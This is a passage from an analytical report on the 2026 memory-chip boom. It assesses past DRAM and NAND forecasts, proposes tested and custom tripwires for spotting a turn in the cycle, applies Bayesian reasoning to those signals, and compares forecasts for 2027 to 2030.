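TrendForce's spending forecast was far too low for DRAM but close for NAND. It expected NAND makers to spend $22.2 billion in 2026. Kwon reports that TrendForce later estimated 2027 spending at $29.9 billion, a rise of 26.7 per cent, which implies that they spent about $23.6 billion in 2026. TrendForce also predicted that NAND would remain scarce throughout 2026, and the benchmark contract price kept rising until October.

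Warnings based on how long the boom had lasted, or how much it differed from the past, did worst. Morgan Stanley's 2021 call, based on slowing price growth, did best. But one success is weak evidence for that signal, and price growth also slowed through most of 2026 while prices kept rising.

Few of these forecasts directly tested memory makers' capital spending as a signal. Morgan Stanley's prediction of an HBM surplus came closest, because a surplus during an AI boom would have required supply to grow faster than demand. It was also the most clearly wrong of the 2024 warnings.

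### Right direction, wrong size

Research firms that expected a strong 2026 were right, but they badly underestimated how strong. The table shows forecasts of total memory revenue in the order the firms made them.

| Forecast | Revenue in 2026 | Revenue in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, early 2026 | $552bn | $843bn |
| Gartner, April | $633bn | $748bn |
| TechInsights, April | $706bn | – |
| TrendForce, May | $889bn | $1,283bn |
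| Gartner, August | $837bn | $1,076bn |
| TrendForce, November | About $1,007bn | $1,572bn |

TrendForce's first forecast in the table, reported by SemiMedia, already had revenue more than doubling, but it was still 45 per cent below the November estimate implied by the firm's growth rates for 2027. The NAND part was even further off. DRAMeXchange put NAND revenue at $147 billion, less than half the later figure of $325 billion. TrendForce's May forecast was 12 per cent below the November estimate, although a third of the year had passed.

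Other firms' forecasts were also too low. Gartner (2026) predicted in April that the average DRAM price would rise by 125 per cent over the year, but TrendForce's May revenue forecast implied that the price would more than triple. TechInsights' *McClean Report April 2026* (2026) forecast a record 248 per cent rise in memory revenue, which was closer but still too low. Gartner raised its 2026 forecast by 32 per cent between April and August.

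Since makers could add little supply in 2026, nearly all of these errors came from prices. In a shortage, a small mistake about supply or demand can cause a large mistake about price, and therefore about revenue. If buyers cut their purchases by only 1 per cent when the price rises by 10 per cent, and supply turns out to be 3 per cent lower than expected, the price must rise roughly 30 per cent more than expected to balance the market.

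The revisions were also mostly upward. If forecasters adjusted fully to each piece of news, the next revision would be about as likely to be down as up. The series of increases suggests that they adjusted too slowly, perhaps because each new figure looked implausible beside the last. ifeng reported the November figures as a cut, but they were still above those of May, so TrendForce must have raised its 2027 forecast above the November level in between. The record covers only one upswing, so nobody can tell from it whether forecasters would be just as slow to lower their estimates in a slump.

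### Heavy investment and poor returns in shipping

Cargo shipping has similar investment booms and better data on what follows them. Owners order new ships when freight rates are high, shipyards take a year or more to deliver them, and many ships then arrive together. In *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment* (2015), Robin Greenwood and Samuel Hanson found that for ships carrying dry cargo such as coal and grain, high earnings went with high prices for used ships and heavy orders for new ones, and that poor returns followed.

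Ships suit this kind of study because owners trade them second-hand, which lets researchers measure the return on owning one. In an invented example, an investor pays $60 million for a ship in a boom and earns $12 million in a year, after which the ship is worth $40 million. The return is −13 per cent, despite the high earnings. Another investor pays $25 million in a slump and earns only $3 million in a year, but the ship's value rises to $30 million, so the return is 32 per cent.

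Greenwood and Hanson attribute the pattern to two mistakes. Shipowners expect high demand to last longer than it does, and they do not fully allow for the ships that their competitors will order in response to the same high rates. In the researchers' model, even modest errors cause big swings in prices and investment.

Some evidence suggests a similar pattern in chips. *Cyclical industrial dynamics* (2010), a study of the global semiconductor industry, found that total investment rises and falls with the cycle, and that companies that invested during downturns did well afterward. Those companies may have been stronger to begin with, since weak ones can rarely afford to build in a slump. But the result fits Shih's and Aasholm's view that the best time to invest is when the industry has the least money.

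Memory makers should be less prone than shipowners to underestimating how much their competitors will build. Shipping has many owners, while the three large memory makers can watch one another's fabs closely and have sold part of their future output under contract. The shipowners' other mistake, overestimating how long high demand would last, is harder to rule out, because a memory maker can't judge how long AI demand will last from the number of its competitors or their building plans.

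Surpluses may also end sooner in memory than in shipping. A ship can work for more than 20 years, and demand for cargo grows slowly. Memory makers have considered 20 per cent annual growth in bits normal, so if they stopped expanding, demand growing at that rate would absorb a 20 per cent surplus in about a year. Continued node migration would slow this in practice.

Greenwood and Hanson's result is about returns, so it matters more to people who own memory shares than to those who forecast AI computing. It also doesn't show when the cycle will turn. Heavy investment in 2026 and 2027 would be a reason to expect lower returns over the following years, but an investor who sold as soon as spending looked high could miss much of the boom.

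## Setting tripwires for a change of phase

Investors can test a warning sign only if they decide beforehand what would count as a warning. A tripwire is a threshold set in advance. When a measure crosses it, investors must revise their judgement of which phase the cycle is in. A complete definition of a tripwire includes the measure, the threshold, the source, the release date, the phase change it would show and what would cancel it.

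For example, an analyst might treat DRAM as moving from shortage to surplus if the spot price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip stays below the latest contract price for four weeks. DRAMeXchange publishes spot prices every trading day and contract prices at the end of the month, so the analyst can check at the start of each month. The analyst would drop this view if the spot price rose back above the contract price and stayed there for four weeks. Without a rule for reversing the call, an investor who has already sold can keep finding reasons to stay out of the market.

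A tripwire is also more useful with a deadline. In November 2026, JPMorgan said that evidence from the next three to four months would determine whether a chip downturn was taking shape, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Finds No Broad Peak Signal Across Semiconductor Cycle* (2026).

### A threshold with a test behind it

Few analysts have checked their thresholds against history. Jewell (2021) did so in *Semiconductor CapEx too strong?*, using yearly figures for the whole chip industry since 1984. He set a warning line at 27 per cent growth in capital spending, after which chip sales fell within two to three years, and a danger line at 56 per cent, after which sales fell or slowed sharply the next year.

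| Year | Growth in capital spending | Growth in chip sales | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 106% | 46% | Sales fell 17% in 1985 |
| 1995 | 75% | 42% | Sales fell 9% in 1996 |
| 2000 | 82% | 37% | Sales fell 32% in 2001 |
| 1988, 2004, 2010 | Over 56% | – | Growth slowed by at least 21 points, but sales did not fall the next year |
| 2006 | 27% | 9% | Growth slowed for three years, and sales fell 9% in 2009 |
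| 2017 | 29% | 22% | Sales fell 12% in 2019 |

Jewell then forecast that sales growth would slow and that sales might fall in 2023, because estimates put growth in capital spending at 28 per cent for 2021. The final increase in capital spending was 35 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor Industry CapEx Set for Steepest Decline Since 2008*, and SemiWiki reports that chip sales fell by 8.2 per cent in 2023.

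That is a good result, but only one forecast. Jewell chose the lines after seeing the earlier cases, and the 2006 figure sits exactly on the warning line. Sales fell in the year after only three of the six danger years, and growth of 40 per cent would almost certainly have slowed anyway. SemiWiki shows that every big peak in sales growth since 1984 coincided with a peak in capital-spending growth, so crossing a line may mean little more than that the industry is booming. Because Jewell started from surges in spending, his cases don't show how many downturns came without one.

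A threshold also applies only to the measure it came from. Jarrell's *The Semiconductor Cycle Has Split in Two* cites SEMI's forecast that sales of all chip equipment will rise by 23.2 per cent in 2026 and sales of DRAM equipment by 39 per cent. The first figure is below Jewell's warning line and the second is above it, but Jewell tested neither measure.

Some analysts use the calendar instead of tripwires. In August 2025, MKW Ventures (2025) predicted a memory correction in 2026 on the grounds that memory follows a four-year cycle. Server DRAM contract prices roughly tripled in the first half of 2026. A calendar rule doesn't specify any measurement that would cancel the forecast, so its user learns of a mistake only when the year is over.

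### Whether the buyers can keep spending

Handy's warning about cloud companies rests on their capital spending as a share of revenue, which anyone can calculate from published accounts. For the six companies he follows, that share was 12–15 per cent until 2024, then rose to about 25 per cent. He argues in Electronic Design that managers plan for a set share, and that investors object when a larger share reduces profits.

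The ratio therefore measures strain, which can last. A tripwire just above the old range would have gone off in 2024 and stayed on throughout the memory boom. One set at 25 per cent would have been no more useful. If the six companies' capital spending rose by 98 per cent in 2026, as TrendForce forecast for the major cloud companies, and their revenue rose by an assumed 20 per cent, capital spending would reach about 41 per cent of revenue. Higher memory prices would account for much of the increase.

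The ratio of investment to revenue also depends on which revenue is counted. *Everyone’s looking for a bubble. No one sees the stampede* reports that the ratio fell from 6.1 to 4.7 in five months. Ratios that high only make sense if the revenue comes from AI alone. This ratio can fall while Handy's rises if AI revenue grows faster than investment but the companies' total revenue grows more slowly than investment.

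Cuts in spending guidance are closer to the event that memory makers fear, but one weak quarter isn't enough evidence. Handy noted that the six companies' capital spending barely rose in the third quarter of 2025, largely because Microsoft spent less, yet cloud companies went on to spend far more in 2026. A stricter rule would require at least two of the largest companies to cut their full-year plans. The analyst should then allow for memory prices, because if memory makes up half of a budget and its price falls by 30 per cent, a company can cut the budget by 15 per cent and still buy the same hardware.

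Free cash flow, the cash a business generates minus its capital spending, shows which buyers depend on outside money. TrendForce reported in July 2026 that it had turned negative at some cloud companies. Oracle's was about −$24 billion in its 2026 fiscal year, according to theCUBE Research's *Forecasting the AI bubble*. A company with negative free cash flow can keep buying memory for as long as lenders and shareholders will fund it, so a failed fundraising or a delayed project is a better tripwire than the negative figure.

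According to 金融界's *摩根大通称半导体四项核心指标未发出见顶预警，行业上行周期有望延续至2028年* (2026), JPMorgan thinks unsold GPUs could pile up if US limits on exports to Southeast Asia coincided with a funding freeze for the smaller companies that rent out accelerators. The bank thinks a 5 to 10 per cent fall in demand in some areas would not be enough to set off a general retreat by buyers.

### Prices, stocks and equipment orders

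A falling spot price alone is a poor trigger. In spring 2026 the spot price of DDR4 fell for the first time in nearly a year, while TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would rise another 58 to 63 per cent in the second quarter (Tom's Hardware, *DDR4 spot prices fall for first time in nearly a year*). A rule that required the spot price to fall below the contract price would probably have avoided this false alarm, since spot prices were still well above contract prices in February, according to Read.

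Slowing price growth has a mixed record as a signal of a peak. Morgan Stanley used it successfully in 2021, but in September 2024 the bank used it again to predict that the cycle would peak in that year's fourth quarter. Daum's *Samsung, SK hynix shares fall after Morgan Stanley warns* quotes its claim that "our peak cycle signposts are flashing red now". The bank also pointed to rising investment in DRAM and HBM, and estimated that HBM supply in 2024 would exceed demand by two-thirds, according to TrendForce (2024), but HBM stayed scarce. An analyst who uses slowing price growth therefore needs a second condition, such as a spot price below the contract price.

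JPMorgan considers inventory the most important measure. It estimates that cloud companies hold two to three weeks of AI chips, compared with 10 to 12 weeks in the 2018 downturn. A tripwire at six weeks would be roughly halfway between the two. It would have to be checked only against JPMorgan's estimates, because another broker may count differently. KB Securities puts US cloud companies' inventory of AI memory at 10 days, according to 财联社's *AI存储超级周期生变？* (2026). The 31 weeks of inventory that the memory industry held in early 2023 would be useless as a threshold, because prices had already been falling for about a year.

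Cancelled or postponed equipment orders usually confirm a downturn that has already started, as SEMI found in 2018, and capital intensity also tends to pass its past peak late. Bits&Chips compares the chip industry's capital intensity with its five-year average. This removes the need to choose a past peak, but prices still distort the ratio. JPMorgan avoids that distortion by tracking equipment spending in dollars. It calculates that spending by 2026 was about 60 per cent above its 2022 low, a much smaller rise than in earlier cycles.

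### Signs of acceleration

An observer who watches only for the end of a boom will miss evidence that the shortage is getting worse. TechInsights' *The Ceiling Became the Floor* (2026) reports that DRAM prices in the first quarter of 2026 rose above the firm's highest modelled scenario, and that large buyers were committing to volumes years ahead. A price above the top of a published range is a useful tripwire because the forecaster set the threshold in advance.

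Long-term contracts are harder to interpret. TechInsights treats them as evidence of scarcity, while Wccftech's *Peak DRAM Prices In Sight* links Samsung's and SK Hynix's contracts to a peak in prices. JPMorgan found no broad warning in chip stocks, capacity or delivery times, but EconoTimes reports that the bank was most cautious about long-term memory pricing. Buyers are most eager to lock in supply when they fear a shortage, while makers are most eager to lock in prices when they think prices can't rise much further. The terms help show which motive is behind a contract. New take-or-pay contracts with deposits and price floors that haven't fallen point to a lasting shortage, while lower floors suggest that buyers are gaining bargaining power.

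Bringing a new fab forward should let designers ship more accelerators in a year or two, but it also raises the risk of a surplus after that. An analyst should record it as a sign of both.

### A set of tripwires

The table lists the earliest warnings of surplus first, then the signs of acceleration. Thresholds marked "Custom" are reasonable starting points, but nobody has tested them against past cycles.

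| Tripwire | Source and release | What it would show, and when | What cancels it | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip industry's capital spending up over 27% in a year | TechInsights' *Semiconductor CAPEX Forecast* (2026), quarterly | Surplus in 1–3 years | Makers cut budgets before installing machines | Medium; Jewell tested it on all chips |
| Cloud companies' capital spending over 25% of revenue | Company accounts, quarterly | Strain on buyers, with no fixed lead | Revenue catches up | Low; custom |
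| A cloud company with negative free cash flow delays projects for lack of funds | Accounts and earnings calls, quarterly | Surplus, perhaps in 2–4 quarters | New funding | Unknown; custom |
| Two large cloud companies cut full-year spending plans | Earnings calls, about late January, April, July and October | Surplus in 1–2 quarters | Cheaper memory explains the cuts | Medium; custom |
| Contract price growth under 5% for two quarters | TrendForce, quarterly | Surplus, up to several quarters later | Spot price stays above contract price | Low; custom, though similar rules were right in 2021 and wrong in 2024 |
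| Spot price below contract price for four weeks | DRAMeXchange, daily and month-end | Surplus within weeks or months | Spot price back above for four weeks | Medium; custom |
| Cloud companies hold over six weeks of AI chips | JPMorgan, irregular | Surplus under way | Stocks back under four weeks | Medium; custom, based on 2018 |
| Two memory makers postpone equipment | Earnings calls, quarterly | Confirms a surplus | Deliveries resume | High but late; checked on four cycles |
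| Makers' capital intensity above its last peak | Company accounts, quarterly | Confirms a surplus | Revenue recovers | Low and late; custom |
| *Acceleration:* two makers bring clean rooms forward by six months | Earnings calls, quarterly | More AI chips in 1–2 years, surplus risk later | Machines do not follow | Medium; custom |
| *Acceleration:* new prepaid or take-or-pay contracts with undiminished floors | Earnings calls, quarterly | Longer shortage | Floors fall | Medium; custom |
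| *Acceleration:* prices above a forecaster's highest scenario | TechInsights, irregular | Deeper shortage now | Prices back inside the range | Medium; custom |

### How far one signal should move a forecast

Bayes' rule gives the size of the revision. Suppose an analyst sees a 20 per cent chance of a turn within a year, and a signal that appears before 70 per cent of turns and in 30 per cent of other years. In 100 such years, 20 would bring a turn, and the signal would appear in 14 of them. It would also appear in 24 of the other 80. A turn would therefore follow 14 of the 38 signals, or about 37 per cent:

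(0.20 × 0.70) ÷ (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.30) ≈ 0.37

The signal nearly doubles the estimated chance of a turn, but a turn is still less likely than not. If the signal does not appear, the chance drops to about 10 per cent (6 ÷ 62).

The result depends heavily on how often the signal appears in other years. If it appeared in only 10 per cent of them, rather than 30 per cent, the chance of a turn would rise to 64 per cent. If it appeared in half of them, the chance would fall to 26 per cent. This rate can't be estimated from the four past cycles because all of them ended in a slump.

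A second signal with the same record would raise the chance from 37 to 58 per cent if it were independent of the first, but many memory signals aren't independent. When memory prices rise more slowly, growth in contract prices, makers' revenue and South Korean chip exports all tend to slow, so an analyst shouldn't count them as three separate warnings.

Suppose contract price growth has already slowed, which puts the chance of a turn at 37 per cent. Suppose also that export growth then slows in 90 per cent of years with a turn and 80 per cent of years without one. Seeing export growth slow raises the chance of a turn only to 40 per cent, because it would probably have slowed either way.

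Grouping tripwires into prices, inventories, buyers' finances and supply plans removes the worst double counting, but some remains. For example, high memory prices also reduce cloud companies' free cash flow.

### False alarms and missed turns

Morgan Stanley's 2024 downgrade of SK Hynix shows what a false alarm can cost an investor. The bank cut its target price from 260,000 won to 120,000, and the shares closed 6 per cent lower on the next trading day, according to KED Global's *SK Hynix shares nosedive after Morgan Stanley downgrade* (2024). At that close they were up 7.3 per cent for the year. Five weeks later they were up more than 40 per cent, so anyone who had sold at the earlier close missed a gain of about 30 per cent. Bloomberg's *Morgan Stanley Analysts Say They Were Wrong on SK Hynix Target* (2024) reports that the bank admitted it had been wrong about the stock in the near term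 but stood by its call on the cycle.

Missing a turn can cost more than acting on a false alarm, as Micron's 56 per cent fall in 2018 shows. If acting on a false alarm costs F and failing to act before a real turn costs M, acting makes sense when the chance of a turn is above F ÷ (F + M). The figures in the table are invented.

| Decision | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed turn | Act if the chance is above |
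|---|---|---|---|
| Investor sells $100 of shares | $30 gain missed | $50 loss | 38% |
| Phone maker waits instead of signing a $100 supply contract | $50, as the price rises to $150 | $30, as the price falls to $70 | 63% |

The investor holds the shares at 37 per cent, but only just, and sells them at 58 per cent. The phone maker should sign the contract in both cases.

A forecaster of AI computing can weight the outcomes with and without a turn in the memory cycle by their probability, rather than choosing one. If designers would ship 20 million accelerators without a turn and 14 million with one, a 37 per cent chance of a turn gives an average forecast of about 17.8 million, which the forecaster can easily revise next quarter. The bigger danger is mistaking a memory surplus caused by new fabs, which can mean more accelerators, for one caused by weak demand.

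### When tripwires disagree

If one of two independent signals appears and the other doesn't, they can cancel out. With the 70 and 30 per cent records above, the chance of a turn goes back to exactly 20 per cent.

The absence of a second signal counts against the first only if the second should have appeared by now. Equipment orders usually fall after prices do, so a full order book is weak evidence against an early warning from cloud companies' guidance. An observer in 2018 who waited for every measure to agree would have acted after DRAM prices had fallen. It is better to set a deadline for a later signal to confirm each early warning, based on that warning's usual lead time.

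Some disagreements reflect different products or quantities. NAND can move into surplus while DRAM is still scarce, so the two should be judged separately. For HBM, theCUBE Research considers falling prices healthy if the number of bits sold grows faster, but a warning if that growth also stalls. By contrast, Vellante (2026) reports in *Micron's memory boom* that Micron's DRAM prices rose by more than 60 per cent in a quarter while the number of bits it shipped barely grew, which is a sign of scarcity.

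If a dashboard has no rule for combining its readings, the conclusion depends on the observer's mood. Malcolm Penn of the research firm Future Horizons uses four warning lights: the economy, units sold, prices and capacity. In January 2026 they were a mix of green, red and amber, according to DQIndia's *Global semiconductor industry could grow 12% (18%) in 2026*. Flaherty reports in *Warning signs for semiconductor market in AI boom* that Penn forecast growth of around 12 per cent and dismissed predictions of a trillion-dollar chip market that year. By August, Gartner expected chip revenue to nearly double to more than $1.5 trillion.

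Jarrell and theCUBE Research both look for several signals to weaken together, but neither sets a number. One workable rule is to declare a phase change only when tripwires from two different groups go off within two quarters. Requiring both of two independent signals of the kind above would cut false alarms from 30 to 9 per cent of the years without a turn, but it would miss 51 per cent of turns, compared with 30 per cent for one signal alone. The phone maker in the example could accept that, but an investor who fears a crash more than a missed rally might prefer to sell some shares at the first warning and the rest at the second.

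## Judging the cycle at the end of 2026

On 5 December 2026, DRAM was still in shortage, while NAND was about to move into surplus. The table compares the tripwires with the latest readings, several of which are new. SK Hynix plans to spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity in 2026, up from about 30 trillion in 2025, according to Ganglani. Zhang (2026) reports in *强劲的2027、审慎的2028* that Samsung started building an HBM plant at Onyang about a year ahead of schedule, and that Micron now has 26 long-term agreements, up from 16 in June.

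| Tripwire | Latest reading | Date of reading | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip industry's capital spending up over 27% | SK Hynix up about 33%, Samsung 60%, Micron over 80% | September–October | Probably, but these are only the memory makers |
| Cloud companies' capital spending over 25% of revenue | About 25% in 2025, perhaps 41% in 2026 | Late 2025, then an estimate | Yes, for about a year |
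| A cloud company delays projects for lack of funds | No known case among the largest | 3 December | No |
| Two large cloud companies cut spending plans | US companies raised their 2027 forecasts | 19 November | No |
| Contract price growth under 5% for two quarters | Fourth-quarter forecast: DRAM 10–15%, NAND 8–13% | 18–19 November | No |
| Spot price below contract price for four weeks | DRAM spot price 9–14% above | 27 November | No for DRAM |
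| Cloud companies hold over six weeks of AI chips | Two to three weeks | November | No |
| Two memory makers postpone equipment | SK Hynix and Micron plan to spend more in 2027 | October–December | No |
| Makers' capital intensity above its last peak | Micron about 19% | September | No |
| *Acceleration:* two makers bring clean rooms forward by six months | Samsung's HBM plant a year early, SK Hynix's first Yongin fab three months early | November | By one maker |
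| *Acceleration:* new firm contracts with undiminished floors | Ten more agreements at Micron | November | Unclear, as the floors are secret |
| *Acceleration:* prices above a forecaster's highest scenario | First-quarter DRAM prices | April | Yes, but the reading is old |

Only the cloud companies' spending ratio has clearly crossed a surplus threshold, and it did so a year ago. The memory makers' budgets also suggest a surplus, but both measures signal one some years ahead. DRAM has not changed phase under the rule that tripwires from two groups must go off within two quarters.

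Micron's increase from 16 to 26 contracts is weaker evidence of acceleration than it appears. Deposits and other financial commitments rose from $22 billion to $32 billion, so the ten newest contracts brought in an average of about $1 billion each, compared with $1.4 billion for the first 16. This may be because the newer customers are smaller. Some of the 26 contracts also have no pricing terms.

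### The order cuts of autumn 2026

Kwon reports that Chinese buyers began cutting their 2027 orders for server DRAM in early October, and that North American buyers quickly made up the difference. At about the same time, companies across the supply chain began reviewing their production and sales plans for 2027 and 2028, according to Yicai's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026). They worried that US policy might slow data-centre construction, and that Nvidia might change how it finances neoclouds, the smaller companies that rent out accelerators.

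The cuts to orders for solid-state drives followed around the middle of the quarter, and North American buyers only partly made up for them. On 19 November TrendForce forecast that NAND contract prices would fall by up to 5 per cent in the first quarter of 2027 and that every type of NAND would be getting cheaper from the second quarter, according to Evertiq's *NAND flash prices set to fall in 2027* (2026). Spot prices had already dropped by more than 20 per cent as distributors tried to clear stock.

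In July, TrendForce's *NAND Flash Supply Growth to Outpace Demand in 2027* (2026) estimated that supply would fall 4 to 5 per cent short of demand in 2026 and forecast that the shortage would ease only in the second half of 2027. The forecast turning point therefore moved forward by about two quarters in four months.

On 25 November TrendForce lowered its 2027 revenue forecasts to $1,153 billion for DRAM and $419.3 billion for NAND. Two days later it published two scenarios for ordinary DRAM. In the base case, contract prices level off in the second half of 2027 and fall from the first quarter of 2028. In the pessimistic case, they start falling in the fourth quarter of 2027, because server makers cut purchases and companies throughout the supply chain run down their inventories. Sumahon's *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026), from a Japanese phone-news site, adds that this case assumes weaker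 investment by neoclouds and stricter US export rules.

The same cut can leave one market tight and the other in surplus. Suppose, using invented numbers, that North American companies want 120 units of DRAM and 105 of NAND but can get only 100 of each. If Chinese companies then give up 15 units of each, North American buyers take all 15 units of DRAM and are still 5 short, but they take only 5 units of NAND, which leaves 10 unsold.

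The example also shows why the DRAM market is less safe than it looks. North American buyers were 20 units short before the cut and are now only 5 short. If Chinese companies gave up another 15 units, 10 would go unsold. The rapid resale in October is good evidence of unmet demand at that time, but it also met some of that demand.

### Weaker AI demand or a missing part

Chinese companies may have cut their orders because they wanted less AI computing, or because they could not get the accelerators that go with the memory. GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026) points out that a cloud company without GPUs for its next installation has a reason to postpone buying storage too. Its orders would then fall even though it still wanted the computing, and it would order memory again once the accelerators arrived and it had used up its stock.

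TrendForce attributes the cuts to a GPU shortage, high inventories and fierce competition on the price of AI services. The GPU shortage fits the missing-part explanation. High inventories suggest that the companies had bought too much memory earlier, perhaps because they feared a shortage. Price competition points to weaker demand, or at least weaker returns, since lower prices could lead customers to use more AI while leaving the cloud companies with less money to buy hardware. Kwon similarly lists delays in making money from AI.

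Nobody has published how much each reason contributed. Companies that complain of a GPU shortage evidently still want to build, so the shortage probably explains more of the cut than weak demand does.

The cuts began before a new US rule on AI chips came into force, so its start cannot have triggered them. The rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, and took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). By then the DRAM cuts were more than a month old, and the drive cuts had also begun, since TrendForce reported them that day. Buyers may have expected tighter rules, but Evertiq also mentions China's own restrictions on buying foreign GPUs, which could have caused a shortage without any new US rule.

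The rule could still reduce later orders. Sumahon reports that TrendForce thinks the rule and new licensing requirements for foundries that make advanced chips for Chinese designers may slow the growth of Asian DRAM demand. Data centres outside China that rent computing to Chinese companies would probably be the first to cut orders. An analyst should treat such cuts as new evidence, not as a continuation of the October cuts.

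The autumn cuts do little to change a forecast of worldwide AI computing. They mostly affect where the servers go, because HBM supply limits how many accelerators designers can ship in 2027, and another buyer will take any that a Chinese company cannot get.

### What forecasters expect from 2027 to 2030

Memory makers expect a long shortage. SK Hynix said in October that it could last through 2030, and Samsung expects it to last through 2028. Micron said in November that supply would be tighter in both 2027 and 2028 than in 2026. Banks and research firms mostly agree about 2027 but expect prices to fall in 2028.

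| Forecaster | Date | 2027 | 2028 and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, base case | 27 November | DRAM prices rise, then level off; NAND prices fall | DRAM prices fall from the first quarter |
| TrendForce, pessimistic case | 27 November | DRAM prices fall from the fourth quarter | DRAM prices fall faster |
| Goldman Sachs | 22 November | DRAM 5.1% short; average price up 32% | DRAM 1.2% short; average price down 19% |
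| Morgan Stanley | 9 November | New fabs start up late in the year | Makers' profitability declines |
| Micron | November | Tighter than 2026 | Tighter than 2026 in 2028 |
| Samsung | October | Shortage | Shortage through 2028 |
| SK Hynix | 28 October | Shortage | Shortage could last through 2030 |

Goldman's shortage figures come from *"반도체 호시절도 내년까지"…삼전닉스 목표가 잇따라 낮춘 IB들* (Kim, 2026). The bank's price forecasts are for yearly averages, which can rise sharply even if prices hardly move during the year. According to EconoTimes, TrendForce predicted on 18 November that ordinary DRAM prices would rise by 5–10, 3–8, 0–5 and 0–5 per cent in the four quarters of 2027. If prices rose by the midpoint of each range, the server module that costs $370 at the end of 2026 would cost about $441 a year later, or 19 per cent more. But its average price for 2027 would be 38 per cent higher than for 2026,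 because it was much cheaper in early 2026. TrendForce and Goldman therefore roughly agree about DRAM in 2027.

Goldman and TrendForce disagree about NAND prices. Goldman forecasts a 20 per cent rise in the average price in 2027. TrendForce expects revenue to grow by 29 per cent and bit supply by 25–30 per cent, which implies that the average price will hardly change if makers sell everything they produce.

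In a hypothetical example, a NAND chip costs $60, $80, $95 and $105 in successive quarters of 2026, an average of $85. To match Goldman's forecast, the price would have to average $102 in 2027, only slightly below the final quarter's $105. To match TrendForce's, it would have to average $85 again, which means falling to roughly $70 by the end of the year. Prices could therefore fall during 2027 under either forecast, but they would fall much further under TrendForce's.

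Moody's, the credit-rating firm, provides the best evidence that demand will last through 2027. It forecasts that Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Alphabet, Oracle and CoreWeave will spend a combined $1 trillion or more on capital projects that year (Lee, 2026, *Samsung Electronics, SK hynix to maintain strong earnings*). Moody's sees little risk of cuts because the companies have already committed or finalised much of the spending. It also says they would have spent more in 2026 if they could have bought more HBM and server DRAM.

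Some of that trillion dollars will only cover higher memory prices. The companies also need outside money. They generated nearly $650 billion from their operations over the past year, and Moody's says their capital spending has exceeded that cash flow for the first time. If their cash flow grew by 20 per cent, it would reach $780 billion, and they would still have to find at least $220 billion elsewhere. Moody's thinks they may be starting to face limits on how much they can raise. It expects spending in 2028 and 2029 to depend on whether AI developers can earn enough from their customers.

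Neoclouds are more exposed than the largest companies. Kim Yong-kwan, a Samsung president in charge of chip strategy, told a conference on 18 November that they made up only about 8 per cent of the market, so their funding problems posed little threat to AI growth. But the DRAM shortage is also small. If the 8 per cent referred to DRAM demand and neoclouds halved their purchases, demand would fall by 4 per cent. That would remove most of the 5.1 per cent shortage Goldman expects in 2027 and all of the shortage it expects in 2028. Other buyers would take some of the chips, as they did in October.

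### Chinese memory capacity

China's NAND makers are already large enough to affect the market. YMTC supplied 14 per cent of the world's NAND bits in the second quarter of 2026 and 16 per cent in the third. TrendForce expects Chinese makers to reach nearly 19 per cent of output in 2027 as they install new equipment, while most other makers rely on upgrading existing lines. If the Chinese share rises from 15 to 19 per cent and total supply grows by 27 per cent, Chinese makers will account for about a third of the extra bits. By November, YMTC had also begun to negotiate more flexibly on price, according to Kwon.

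In DRAM, Chinese supply matters more in 2028. Goldman forecasts that CXMT's bit supply will grow by 48 per cent in 2026, 36 per cent in 2027 and 32 per cent in 2028. If CXMT makes 8 per cent of the world's DRAM bits in 2026 and total supply grows by 21 per cent a year, the bits it adds in 2028 would equal about 2.4 per cent of world supply, twice the shortage Goldman expects that year. If CXMT's expansion stalled, the market would stay clearly short.

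CXMT is a smaller threat in HBM. Goldman expects it to enter the market in 2027 with two older generations, HBM2E and HBM3, and to have a 6 per cent share in 2028. Rubin uses HBM4, so these stacks would mainly help Chinese accelerator makers. Using wafers for HBM would also slow the growth in CXMT's bit supply.

A former head of Samsung's chip business warned in June of a "surge" in Chinese supply in the second half of 2027 or early 2028, according to PC Gamer's *Former Samsung boss predicts the memory crisis could be over*. He also thought demand might fall after 2028 if technology companies earned poor returns on their investment. His warning is notable because it runs against Samsung's interests, but he had reason to stress the danger because he was arguing that South Korea should prepare for the end of the boom.

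### The case for a weaker cycle

The first part of the case is that most HBM is made to order, which gives its makers less reason to build up unsold stock. Hutcheson, in *The HBM race*, still considers memory fundamentally cyclical, but doubts that HBM will become standardised because its makers would have to give up their advantage.

The economics of HBM support this view for 2027. TrendForce expects HBM4 to sell for $3 to $5.50 per gigabit that year, while the fourth-quarter contract price of ordinary DRAM works out at about $3.40. Because HBM needs about three times as much wafer area per bit, the area that earns $3.40 from ordinary DRAM would earn at most about $1.80 from HBM. Ordinary DRAM prices would have to fall by nearly half for HBM to earn as much from the same area, and further still to offset the extra cost of stacking. Makers therefore have little reason to produce more HBM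 than customers have ordered.

The second part of the case is that contracts could moderate price swings, as TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* argues. The report also argues that makers' long-run margins will probably settle above those of earlier cycles. It forecasts that the three large makers will earn about $1.7 trillion in operating income from DRAM between 2026 and 2028.

Third, new fabs no longer add bits as quickly as before, partly because so many wafers go to HBM. TrendForce expects fabs opening in 2027 to contribute substantial output only in 2028. If AI demand keeps growing at its present rate, supply may never exceed it by enough to cause a severe glut.

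This view does not require prices to keep rising. Goldman estimated that if memory prices fell as far as they did in recent severe downturns, Samsung's operating profit for 2028 would be 54 per cent below the bank's main forecast, but its operating margin would still be 35 per cent. By contrast, SK Hynix lost money in the 2023 slump.

The firms that hold this view have different interests. SK Hynix and Micron want customers to sign contracts and investors to accept larger budgets. TechInsights sells research to the chip industry but has no manufacturing capacity to sell, so its support is more independent than the chipmakers'.

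### The case for an ordinary bust

Morgan Stanley and the former Samsung executive expect higher supply to end the boom, as do Goldman and TrendForce to a lesser extent. Their strongest argument is that fabs opening in late 2027 will reach volume output in 2028, when CXMT will also be expanding and cloud companies will depend more on outside money.

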